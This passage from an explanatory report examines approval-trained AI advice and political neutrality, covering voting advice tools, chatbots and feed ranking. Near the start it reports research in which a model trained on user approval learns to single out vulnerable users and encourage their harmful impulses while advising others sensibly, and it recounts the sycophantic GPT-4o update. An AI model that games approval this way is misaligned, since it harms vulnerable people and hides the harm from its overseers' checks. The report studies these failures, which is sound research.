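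Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward bad advice. In a therapy-like setting, they made most users independent-minded and a few gullible or overdependent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged their harmful impulses, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The scoring rule was the same for all users. An average approval rating, or a spot check of ordinary conversations, would probably fail to reveal the problem.

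The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments show what approval training can produce, but not how often it happens. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, and they describe one of their other settings as unrealistic. Simulated users also differ from people. *PRISM-X (2026)* compared the two and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so. Flattery from either side encouraged more from the other when the users were real, but models flattered simulated users less as those users flattered them more. This difference is a serious problem for studies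 of long conversations, but it matters less here because Williams and colleagues used exchanges of only one or two turns. The bigger doubt is whether enough real users would reward the same bad answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some evidence on real users comes from a flawed update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

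OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In some cases the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

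Before OpenAI released the update, its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

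This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and several things changed at once, so it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery. But it shows that real users' approval failed to reveal the problem and helped get the update released.

OpenAI also had a standard other than user approval, because its published rules for its models already discouraged flattery. It judged that users were better off without the version they had liked. It was probably right, but this was a judgement about what is good for people. A company that deferred entirely to its users' ratings would have had no grounds for withdrawing the update until the ratings fell.

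OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but not necessarily with influence that lasts, since planning further ahead is what made it worthwhile to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### Changed decisions, unchanged ratings

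Even if approval is a poor target, a drop in approval might still be a useful warning, since people who feel pushed around should rate an assistant lower. Velez and colleagues' participants did give slightly lower ratings. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a case where approval gave no such warning.

The researchers asked 240 people to rank the shares of three real but anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The evidence supported several rankings. Each participant then discussed the choice with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and ranked the shares again. The AI matched its manner to some participants' personalities, framed its arguments around others' circumstances and values, and did both or neither for the rest. Personalisation didn't change the recommendation or the evidence behind it.

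Matching people's personality had no reliable effect on their decisions. Framing the arguments around their lives increased the share who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the changes tended towards the AI's recommendation. These people also said they felt more influenced, but the researchers detected no difference in how they rated the AI's correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, or in their willingness to use it again.

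With only 240 participants, the experiment could have missed a small change in the ratings. A choice between three similar shares is also easy to sway, and people may hold their political views more firmly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation never added more than a point in the British experiments on 707 political issues. But choosing how to support a cause may be more like choosing shares than changing sides. The woman with ten hours already opposes the road, and she could reasonably canvass, write or post. If an assistant talked her out of writing to the council by framing online posting around her children's school, she might rate the assistant just as highly as before. To notice the change, its designer would have to record her plans before and after the advice, which a thumbs-up button doesn't do.

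## Observation of voting advice from questionnaires and chatbots

Voting advice applications are the oldest civic advice tools that take the user's views as given, and their makers don't train them to change minds or win approval. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) traces them to 1989, when a paper version of the Dutch StemWijzer reached 500 people. By 2002, 2.6 million Dutch voters, a quarter of the electorate, were using such tools. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* (Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues) estimates that more than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

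In Germany, a government agency for civic education runs the most popular voting advice tool, and in other countries newspapers and public broadcasters often run it. Most of these publishers want people to understand politics better and to vote, so their tools are a good place to look for neutral advice, if such advice is possible.

### From answers to a ranking

WhoGetsMyVote, which Germann and colleagues ran for the 2024 UK general election, is a typical example. It showed users 25 policy statements and asked how far they agreed with each on a five-point scale. Experts had already placed each party on the same scale. The tool compared users' answers with the parties' positions and showed a bar chart of the parties, from closest to most distant.

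The builders of a voting advice questionnaire first have to write its statements. According to Walgrave and colleagues, builders start from a long list and cut it down, looking for statements that deal with important topics, cover many different issues and separate the parties from one another. In some countries the parties can veto a statement or negotiate its wording.

The tool then needs a rule for measuring distance. Suppose a voter and two parties each rate three statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree").

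| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | A's difference | B's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the new road | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsidise bus fares | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tax second homes more | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

WhoGetsMyVote used city-block distance, which adds up the differences. By that rule A is closer, with a distance of 2 compared with 3 for B. Straight-line distance squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root. That gives √4 = 2 for A and √3 ≈ 1.73 for B, so B is closer. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Whether it should depends on which the voter minds more, and the questionnaire had no question about that.

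Other choices can change the result. If the voter marks the road as twice as important as the other issues, A and B tie at 4 under the city-block rule. If the tool offers only "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", B matches her on all three statements and A on two, so B comes first under either rule.

Measuring the distance between a voter and a party assumes a theory of how people choose a party. *Matching voters to parties* (Wagner and Ruusuvirta, 2012) found that these tools mostly assume voters want the party closest to them on the issues. A rival theory, the directional model, holds that people prefer a party that takes a firm position on their side of an issue. A voter who mildly favours the bus subsidy might answer 4. Parties at 3 and 5 are equally close to her, but only the party at 5 wants the subsidy.

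### How much the advice depends on the design

Many real voters are as finely balanced as the one in the table. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used people's answers to StemWijzer to recompute their advice under other spatial models, which are rules for placing voters and parties in relation to each other. A majority of users would have received different advice under another model.

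For some users, a change in the top-ranked party may not matter much. Someone who agrees 71% with one party and 70% with another loses little if the two swap places. But Louwerse and Rosema found that the method of calculating matches strongly affected how often each party came first, so the changes didn't cancel out across users.

Walgrave and colleagues tested how the choice of statements affects voting advice. Political scientists from four universities had drawn up a shortlist of 50 statements for a Belgian tool, Doe De Stemtest, which used 36 of them in 2007. From the about 937 billion possible sets of 36, the researchers drew 500,000 at random. They ran each set on the answers of 1,000 Belgians and counted how often each party came first.

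| Party or alliance | Share of the 2007 vote | Average share of advice | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats | 29.6% | 16.0% | 4.1 |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 19.0% | 12.5% | 3.6 |
| Liberals | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3.9 |
| Socialists | 16.3% | 39.2% | 7.2 |
| Greens | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.5 |

Across half a million selections drawn, the share of people for whom the Christian democrats came first ranged from 5% to 32%, and the liberals' share ranged from 0.3% to 23%. In about two-thirds of selections, the Christian democrats' share was within roughly 4 points of its average. When the researchers gave more weight to the issues each party emphasised in its manifesto, the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 points to 5.5.

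The simulation probably understates how much separate tools differ, because any two selections of 36 from the same 50 statements have at least 22 in common. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison of two Dutch tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, at the 2006 election. It found that only 43% of people who used both got identical advice. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of a sample of voters, and Kieskompas recommended it to 12%. The two tools may have differed in their calculations as well as their statements, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

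People vote partly on leaders, records in office and habit, none of which the questionnaire covers, so the gap between the Belgian socialists' 39% and their 16% of the vote isn't necessarily bias. The Dutch researchers Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel preferred methods whose advice matched how people had voted. The Belgian shortlist did badly by that standard, but a tool that met it perfectly would tell everyone to vote as they did last time.

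*A perfect match?* (2014) compared the Belgian tool's output with a different benchmark, each voter's closeness to the parties on a left-right scale, and found the two similar. Whether the tool looks biased therefore depends on the benchmark a critic picks, much as a feed's apparent bias depends on the baseline.

### What the safeguards can fix

Builders have answered criticism mainly by letting parties approve or correct their own positions and by publishing the statements, the positions and the formula.

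Party approval works well against plain mistakes. If a party has confirmed that it opposes a road, the tool is unlikely to misreport that position. Approval does less to ensure that voters and parties understand the question the same way. A Dutch researcher interviewed in Univers' *Do you let voting tools decide your vote?* explains that users often don't know a term or the current situation, and won't look it up. Parties usually write the explanations themselves, in language better suited to fellow members than to voters.

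Neither safeguard removes the effect of choosing the statements. The 50 Belgian statements had already passed the usual checks. They were balanced across issues and between left-wing and right-wing wording, tested on students and accepted by the parties. Different selections from them still produced very different advice.

Questionnaire builders don't usually check how often their selection of statements will lead to each party being recommended. There is good reason not to, because a team that adjusted its statements until the result looked right would need a view of how often each party deserves to be recommended.

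The rule that statements must distinguish between the parties also tends to exclude issues on which they all agree. If every party supports the new road, a statement about it will probably be dropped, and a voter who cares only about stopping the road will get a ranking based entirely on other issues. The tool can't take her goal into account, even though its designers never judged it.

Publishing a tool's method is valuable mainly because outsiders can rerun the calculation and see who would have come first under another rule. Publication doesn't show that the makers had a good reason for the rule they chose. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, examined tools that place parties on a political map with more than one dimension and found that the tools' creators gave only a very general justification for the underlying model.

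### Whether the advice changes votes

These biases would matter much less if nobody acted on the advice. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies covering 73,673 people in nine countries. They report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
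| Changing one's choice of party | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If 70% of people who don't use a tool voted, an odds ratio of 1.87 would put turnout among users at about 81%, and 1.24 would put it at about 74%. The interval for the experiments includes 1, which would mean the tools have no effect on turnout.

Much of the gap between the two columns probably comes from who uses these tools. People who look up party positions before an election are already more likely to vote, so a difference in turnout between users and non-users in a survey may reflect their interest in politics rather than the tool's effect. Experiments avoid this problem by encouraging a random group to use the tool.

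Experiments have their own problems. In one German experiment, only 65% of the people encouraged to use a tool did so, and 29% of the others used one anyway, which makes any effect harder to detect. Most experiments also measured how many people switched parties. Good advice can reassure a wavering supporter as easily as it can move someone to another party, so the average effect on switching could be zero even if the tool influenced both kinds of voter.

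Germann and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They sent a random half of about 3,350 British voters to WhoGetsMyVote and withheld the completion code for a paid survey until the voters had finished using it. They asked the other half the same 25 questions without showing them a ranking. This let them compare people who saw a party ranked first with people whose answers would have ranked that party first.

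Immediately after using the tool, people were 3.7 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for their top-ranked party. After the election, the effect on actual votes had fallen to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant, but it was 6.7 points among people who had been undecided beforehand. Turnout didn't detectably change. When the researchers looked only at vote switching, as earlier experiments had, they found no effect even among undecided voters.

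A second experiment, on people who used the public version of the tool, found a similar effect on party preferences, but about half as large. Germann and colleagues think paid participants may have read the results more carefully. They also expect larger effects on votes in countries with proportional representation, where voters have less reason to abandon a small party they like.

Combining these results with the Belgian simulation gives a rough estimate of how many votes the choice of statements could change. Suppose 100,000 undecided voters use a tool and respond as the British ones did. Replacing the statements least favourable to the Christian democrats with the most favourable ones would raise the number who see that party ranked first from 5,000 to 32,000, and so add about 1,800 votes (27,000 × 0.067). A more ordinary change of one standard deviation would add about 275.

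Evidence from real elections is somewhat reassuring. Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice tool, reached different cantons at different times, so researchers could compare cantons that had it with those that didn't yet. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) found no effect on turnout, but more voters split their ballots and picked individual candidates. No particular party seemed to benefit.

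The Swiss result is good evidence that a questionnaire can come close to neutrality of effect between parties. But the tool encouraged people to choose individual candidates instead of backing a party as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the tool was neutral between ways of voting.

### Asking a chatbot which party to choose

People use general chatbots to match themselves with parties, although nobody designed them for this. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas. According to Euronews (2025), the authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with 200 typical voter profiles for each party.

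The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one chatbot. The press release names ten parties. If each had the same number of profiles, accurate matching would have put one of any two parties first in at most about a fifth of cases.

The worst result was that some parties, including the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first in the chatbots' advice, even when the input exactly matched their positions. An exact match means a distance of zero, so any sensible distance rule would put that party first, whatever weights the voter chose. The chatbots therefore failed at the task itself, regardless of the contested choices about how to do it. One could object that the authority treated the questionnaires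 as a yardstick even though they also disagree with each other, but that doesn't explain this result.

The press release doesn't establish why. The chatbots may have placed a voter roughly on the left or the right and then named a party that appears often in their training data. Canada's Vox Pop Labs, which makes the Vote Compass questionnaire, says in *Our Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that early research suggests commercial chatbots push people who ask for voting advice towards more extreme positions. It is running experiments to find out how and why.

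Chatbots have improved a great deal since the Dutch test, but newer evidence is also unfavourable. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), published in April, reports that popular chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour certain Danish parties when users asked whom to vote for.

The Dutch authority wants chatbot companies to stop people using their systems for voting advice. It also wants AI systems that give such advice to meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency. Meeting those requirements could fix the failure on exact matches, but it wouldn't settle whether one large disagreement should outweigh three small ones, because a chatbot could apply either rule accurately and consistently.

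### Recommending a candidate without saying so

Voters in the United States used chatbots to prepare for the 2026 midterm elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. He recalled that it had declined to help when he raised politics before.

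A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of what those rules are. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. On its election safeguards page, which NPR quotes, OpenAI says it keeps checking its models for bias so that ChatGPT's answers stay "politically neutral". This statement commits OpenAI to looking for bias but leaves open whether ChatGPT may name the candidate who best fits a user's criteria. Anthropic and Google didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

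The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates, regardless of the rules, and getting facts about voting wrong.

A ban on recommendations would be hard to apply to someone like Johnson. He said he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, in which case he votes for a Democrat or a third party. Once ChatGPT has that rule, telling him whether a Republican belongs to the movement is nearly the same as telling him how to vote. Johnson supplied the criterion, but somebody still has to decide which candidates meet it, and the candidates might disagree.

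The questionnaires rely on a similar distinction. The Dutch authority says that StemWijzer and Kieskompas don't give voting advice and only show which parties best fit the user's preferences. In the British experiment, a bar chart that showed only this fit changed how some undecided people voted.

Johnson's conversation also shows a difficulty that questionnaires handle better. When he brought up immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions taken by the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. Her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less, and ChatGPT avoided assigning her standard Democratic positions without evidence. That was careful, but applying the same standard of evidence to both candidates leaves voters with less information about a newcomer than about an incumbent. With a questionnaire, both candidates can respond to the same statements.

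Another risk, Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR, is that a chatbot might pick out material that supports the way a voter already leans, leaving her more confident without having learned much. Batista added that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers.

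### Chatbots built for voters

Macdonald (2026) describes a chatbot developed by Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto with colleagues at Columbia University. It asks users which issues matter to them and explains where the parties stand on those issues. To limit errors, it bases its answers on passages retrieved from party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

Nearly 2,900 people under 35 with no party allegiance took part in three experiments. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place shortly before the 2024 US election. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and about 4 on others. Sevi found little effect on party preference or voting intention, and says the design is "neutral on purpose".

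The impressive gain in knowledge shows that a civic tool can be useful without telling anyone what to choose. The small effect on preferences is weaker evidence of neutrality, because shifts towards the Democrats and the Republicans could cancel out. The British experiment detected such shifts only because the researchers knew which party the tool had ranked first for each person.

People also seem to like this kind of explanation. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application and found that participants preferred its personalised explanations to a traditional questionnaire, which they found overwhelming. Many distrusted the chatbot, partly because it didn't disclose its sources or training, but most were willing to use something similar again.

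CivicChats, a chatbot for people deciding how to vote on American ballot measures, departs further from the idea of serving whatever views the user brings. Its developers at the University of Chicago think that popular chatbots agree with people too readily. University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes three modes:

- A question-and-answer mode explains what a measure would do and the main considerations on each side.
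- An argumentative mode gives strong arguments against the user's position.
- A reflective mode asks which values lie behind that position and what might change it.

Users can record whether they support a measure and change their answer as they go. The team also built CivicEval, a framework that scores conversations on whether the chatbot was even-handed, challenged the user appropriately and avoided flattery.

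This is a sensible response to sycophancy, and it treats supporters and opponents of a measure alike. But arguing equally with everyone can still shrink the larger side, even if its arguments are just as good. Suppose 60 of 100 users support a measure and 40 oppose it, and the argumentative mode persuades one in ten on each side to switch. Six supporters and four opponents change sides, so support falls to 58.

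CivicChats is also built on a view of how people should decide. Mourad Heddaya, who works on it, said that endorsements "replace deliberation rather than facilitate it". Many voters follow the endorsement of a union or a church because they trust it to know more than they do, which can be a reasonable way for a busy person to vote. A chatbot that asks them to justify each choice promotes a different ideal of citizenship, which may well be a good one but which the users didn't choose.

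Nobody knows yet whether CivicChats improves voters' decisions. The team has preregistered a study that will compare the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. It will assess how well people understand the measures and their tradeoffs, how confident they are and how well they justify their positions.

### Who can inspect the objective

These tools differ most in how much an outsider can find out about what they aim at.

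| Tool | What its makers decide | How an outsider can test it | What is hard to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questionnaire | Statements, party positions, weights and distance rule | Recompute the ranking under other choices | Why the makers rejected other statements |
| General chatbot | Training, instructions and use of sources | Ask many questions and compare the answers | Why it favours one party |
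| The Toronto chatbot | Which documents it draws on, and its instructions | Compare its answers with party documents | Why it stresses one passage over another |
| CivicChats | Modes of conversation and scoring standards | Give it opposite positions and compare its replies | Whether its scoring favours certain kinds of argument |

These differences make a questionnaire easier for critics to test than a chatbot. Louwerse and Rosema could change one part of StemWijzer, the spatial model, and see exactly whose advice changed. The Dutch authority could show that chatbots kept recommending the same two parties, but it couldn't rerun their answers with a different reward signal to find the cause. Even the company might struggle to isolate the cause, because several signals influence a chatbot's training at once.

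An objective can be visible without being neutral. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) present a teaching tool in which users draft a policy and see how much support it would get from 90 people whom an AI had interviewed earlier. A leaderboard rewards the most popular drafts. Users can see that the aim is broad support and that this favours compromise over a demand that only a minority shares. The support figures are less transparent because they are a language model's predictions. These matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time when the researchers checked the two original policies.

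Questionnaires may also become harder to inspect as their makers adopt AI. Vox Pop Labs says it doesn't measure success by time spent or queries served, and that people make every final decision. It treats any AI description of a party's position as a draft to verify. But it is developing features that would search hundreds of thousands of municipal documents for issues to include in Vote Compass. Staff can check every issue the software suggests, but they would have to read the documents themselves to find any it missed.

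## Surveys and ratings of what people want and accept as fair

Researchers have tried two alternatives to relying on clicks. One is to ask users what they want to see and rank content by their responses. The other is to ask people on opposing sides which answers they accept as fair, and treat those answers as neutral.

### Ranking a feed by what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared three ways of choosing posts for the same people. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten posts that the site's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. For each post, they asked whether the person wanted to see others like it on Twitter, and scored the answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and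 −1 for no. Each person's ten highest-scoring posts, out of about twenty, formed a third feed, ranked by stated preference.

Overall, people rated the engagement ranking's posts slightly higher than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

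The stated-preference feed had less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side made up about the same share of both feeds. The stated-preference feed also had fewer posts from political opponents.

Suppose a woman who opposes a new road rates three posts. She rejects one that calls her neighbours selfish and a calm one about shorter ambulance journeys, but approves one that calls the road's supporters corrupt. A feed that follows her answers will be more pleasant for her, but it will show her less of the case for the road. A neighbour who wants the road will likewise get a more pleasant feed with less of the case against it. The feed applies the same rule to both of them without judging what either wants.

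With three possible scores and about twenty posts, some posts must tie. The researchers first broke ties at random. When they broke them in favor of less hostile posts instead, the feed contained far less hostility and didn't show people more from their own side, even though users' answers were the same in both versions. Where users have no preference, the designer's rule decides the order, and here it changed the feed's political content.

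The audit had only about twenty posts per person, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. People might have said yes to polite posts from the other side if the audit had included more of them.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) got a more encouraging result by having 20 young Americans build feeds by hand. Each participant picked one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide that user's feed, then ranked a set of 15 real Facebook posts and removed any that didn't belong. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by engagement.

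The hand-built feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random orderings did. They favoured sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers reliable, and they mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences needn't create echo chambers.

The experiment gives only limited support for that reading. The 15 posts were a deliberate mix of left and right, so most selections would include some of each. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary student and explaining their choices to a researcher, and it is easier to recommend the other side's arguments to someone else than to read them yourself. The engagement feed was a single ordering of 15 posts, so the comparison with random feeds may depend on which posts happened to be popular.

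The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but gave that kind of news at most one of ten coins for their ideal feed. They left out four people whose choices showed no such gap between behavior and ideal. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is, and 20 people are too few to estimate how diverse most users' ideal feeds would be. It is better evidence of how people reason. For example, participants weighed accuracy and diversity against relevance, and one recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more that they didn't want.

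The Twitter audit is the better guide to what a stated-preference feed would do, because people rated posts from their own feeds for their own use. But someone has to decide whether to ask people "do you want posts like this?" or "what should a good feed contain?" Both are questions about stated preferences, and they may well lead to different amounts of exposure to the other side.

### Letting users choose the values

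Asking users about posts one at a time is slow, so Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked about values instead in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes tradition, caring, wealth, tolerance and connection to nature. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by the weighted sum of GPT-4o's ratings.

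In a March 2025 experiment, 141 people looked at two versions of their own X feed, one of which ranked posts by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time. In a July experiment, 250 people chose how much weight to give different values. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed in 73% of trials, and those who changed more than one recognised it in 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

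The order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking. Among 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Engagement feeds were strongest on pleasure and novelty. The feeds people designed gave much more space to values such as caring and equality.

Some recommenders match their users' values more closely. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026) compared the values in readers' book reviews with those in descriptions of the books that standard systems recommended to them. The match was weak but positive. Adding the readers' values to the system improved it.

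Weights on values give users more control, but the designer still makes choices that affect political goals. If the road's opponent gives nature a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post about saving the woods that scores 6 on nature gets 6 points. A post warning that the road will lower house prices scores 5 on wealth, so it gets −2.5 points and sinks to the bottom. This ranking matches her values but works against her goal, because the post about house prices could help her persuade her neighbours.

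On this scale, a post that contradicts a value scores 0, the same as a post that has nothing to do with it. If a user cares only about tolerance, a post attacking tolerance and a post about lunch will tie, whatever weight she gives that value. The system then keeps them in X's original order.

These experiments tested whether people could recognise their feeds, but not whether they would keep using them or how months of reading them would affect their views. X had already ranked all the posts by engagement before the researchers reordered them.

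### A formula for neutrality

Stated preferences help a system serve one user at a time, while Stray's maximum equal approval is meant for answers that opposing sides will both read. He compares it to Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes so that all the major parties can agree their views are presented accurately.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the idea a precise form. Let *s*₁(*y*) be the approval that answer *y* gets from one side, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s*₂(*y*) the approval it gets from the other. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Then

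neutral answer = the *y* on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the town should build the road, and we survey both sides about six possible answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the road | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Argues against the road | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
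| Gives both cases, with more on the benefits | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Gives both cases at equal length | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gives both cases, with more on the harms | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Declines to answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

Declining has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer several other answers. Of the answers on the frontier, the one that gives both cases equal length has the smallest gap, so the rule picks it. A rule that maximised average approval would have picked the answer with more on the benefits. Compared with that answer, the equal-length one lowers supporters' approval by 0.12 and raises opponents' by 0.04.

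The same table shows how a difficult audience can change the result. Suppose the opponents distrust AI and score every answer 0.10 lower. The equal-length answer now has a gap of 0.12, while the one with more on the harms has no gap because both sides rate it 0.58. The side that is harder to please therefore gets an answer that favors it. If a company trained its model on such ratings, each side would have a reason to exaggerate its complaints.

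### Testing it on 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 disputed American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five AI models answered every question in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer made up of a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

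The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues, then read one answer on each issue without knowing which model wrote it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in total. On the researchers' scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side | Issues where it was the neutral answer |
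|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

People who disagree about a policy can still approve of the same answer about it. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers had an average gap of less than 5%, and each side's approval of them was less than 10% lower than for an answer that agreed with that side. This small drop counts against the fear that only flattering chatbots can keep partisan users.

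Default answers leaned liberal overall for every model except Grok. Grok's scores were even overall, but its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Its answers were on the frontier for only 5% of issues. On the rest, another answer would have pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less. The other models' lean also varied by issue, and on school vouchers most of the default answers pleased conservatives more.

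An earlier study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found a similar lean by asking users directly. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted.

On some issues, people approved less of balanced answers than of answers from their own side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on police funding. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

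The participants rated single answers in a paid survey. Their ratings alone can't show whether they would keep using a balanced assistant for a year if they could easily switch to a more agreeable one.

### Who counts as a side

To measure equal approval, researchers first have to decide who the sides are. Stray and colleagues picked one survey question for each issue and divided people by their answers. For abortion, the sides were people who wanted it legal in all or most cases and people who wanted it illegal in all or most cases.

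This is an improvement on sorting everyone into left and right. In the study's data, views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were generally liberal or conservative. But a single question still leaves people out. If the question is "Should the town build the road?", a resident who wants a railway instead has to be grouped with the opponents, and an answer can win the opponents' approval without mentioning a railway.

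The researchers suggest that software could use survey data to identify the sides. In one method, a designer chooses a number of positions, *k*, for a population of *n* people, and the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. In a town of 10,000 with *k* set to 4, a group needs 2,500 people. A group of 600 who oppose all new roads would be guaranteed representation only if *k* were at least 17, and few readers would want an answer with 17 points of view.

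The cutoff matters because equal approval gives the same weight to every group that meets it, whatever the group's size. A group of 2,500 may count as much as one of 5,000, while a group of 2,400 may not count at all. The choice of population also matters, because the county may contain far more people who want the road than the town does.

Stray and colleagues say the method represents "people, not ideas". This is their defence against endless lists of possible positions, and it is reasonable, but the method works less well for those who can't answer surveys. If few people in town care about the animals in the woods, the animals' interests will appear only if one of the larger groups mentions them.

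### Why approval might count as fairness

Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must. In their view, one information source that everyone trusts is better than several that each serve one faction. If the aim is to keep that trust, approval is close to neutrality itself rather than a proxy for it.

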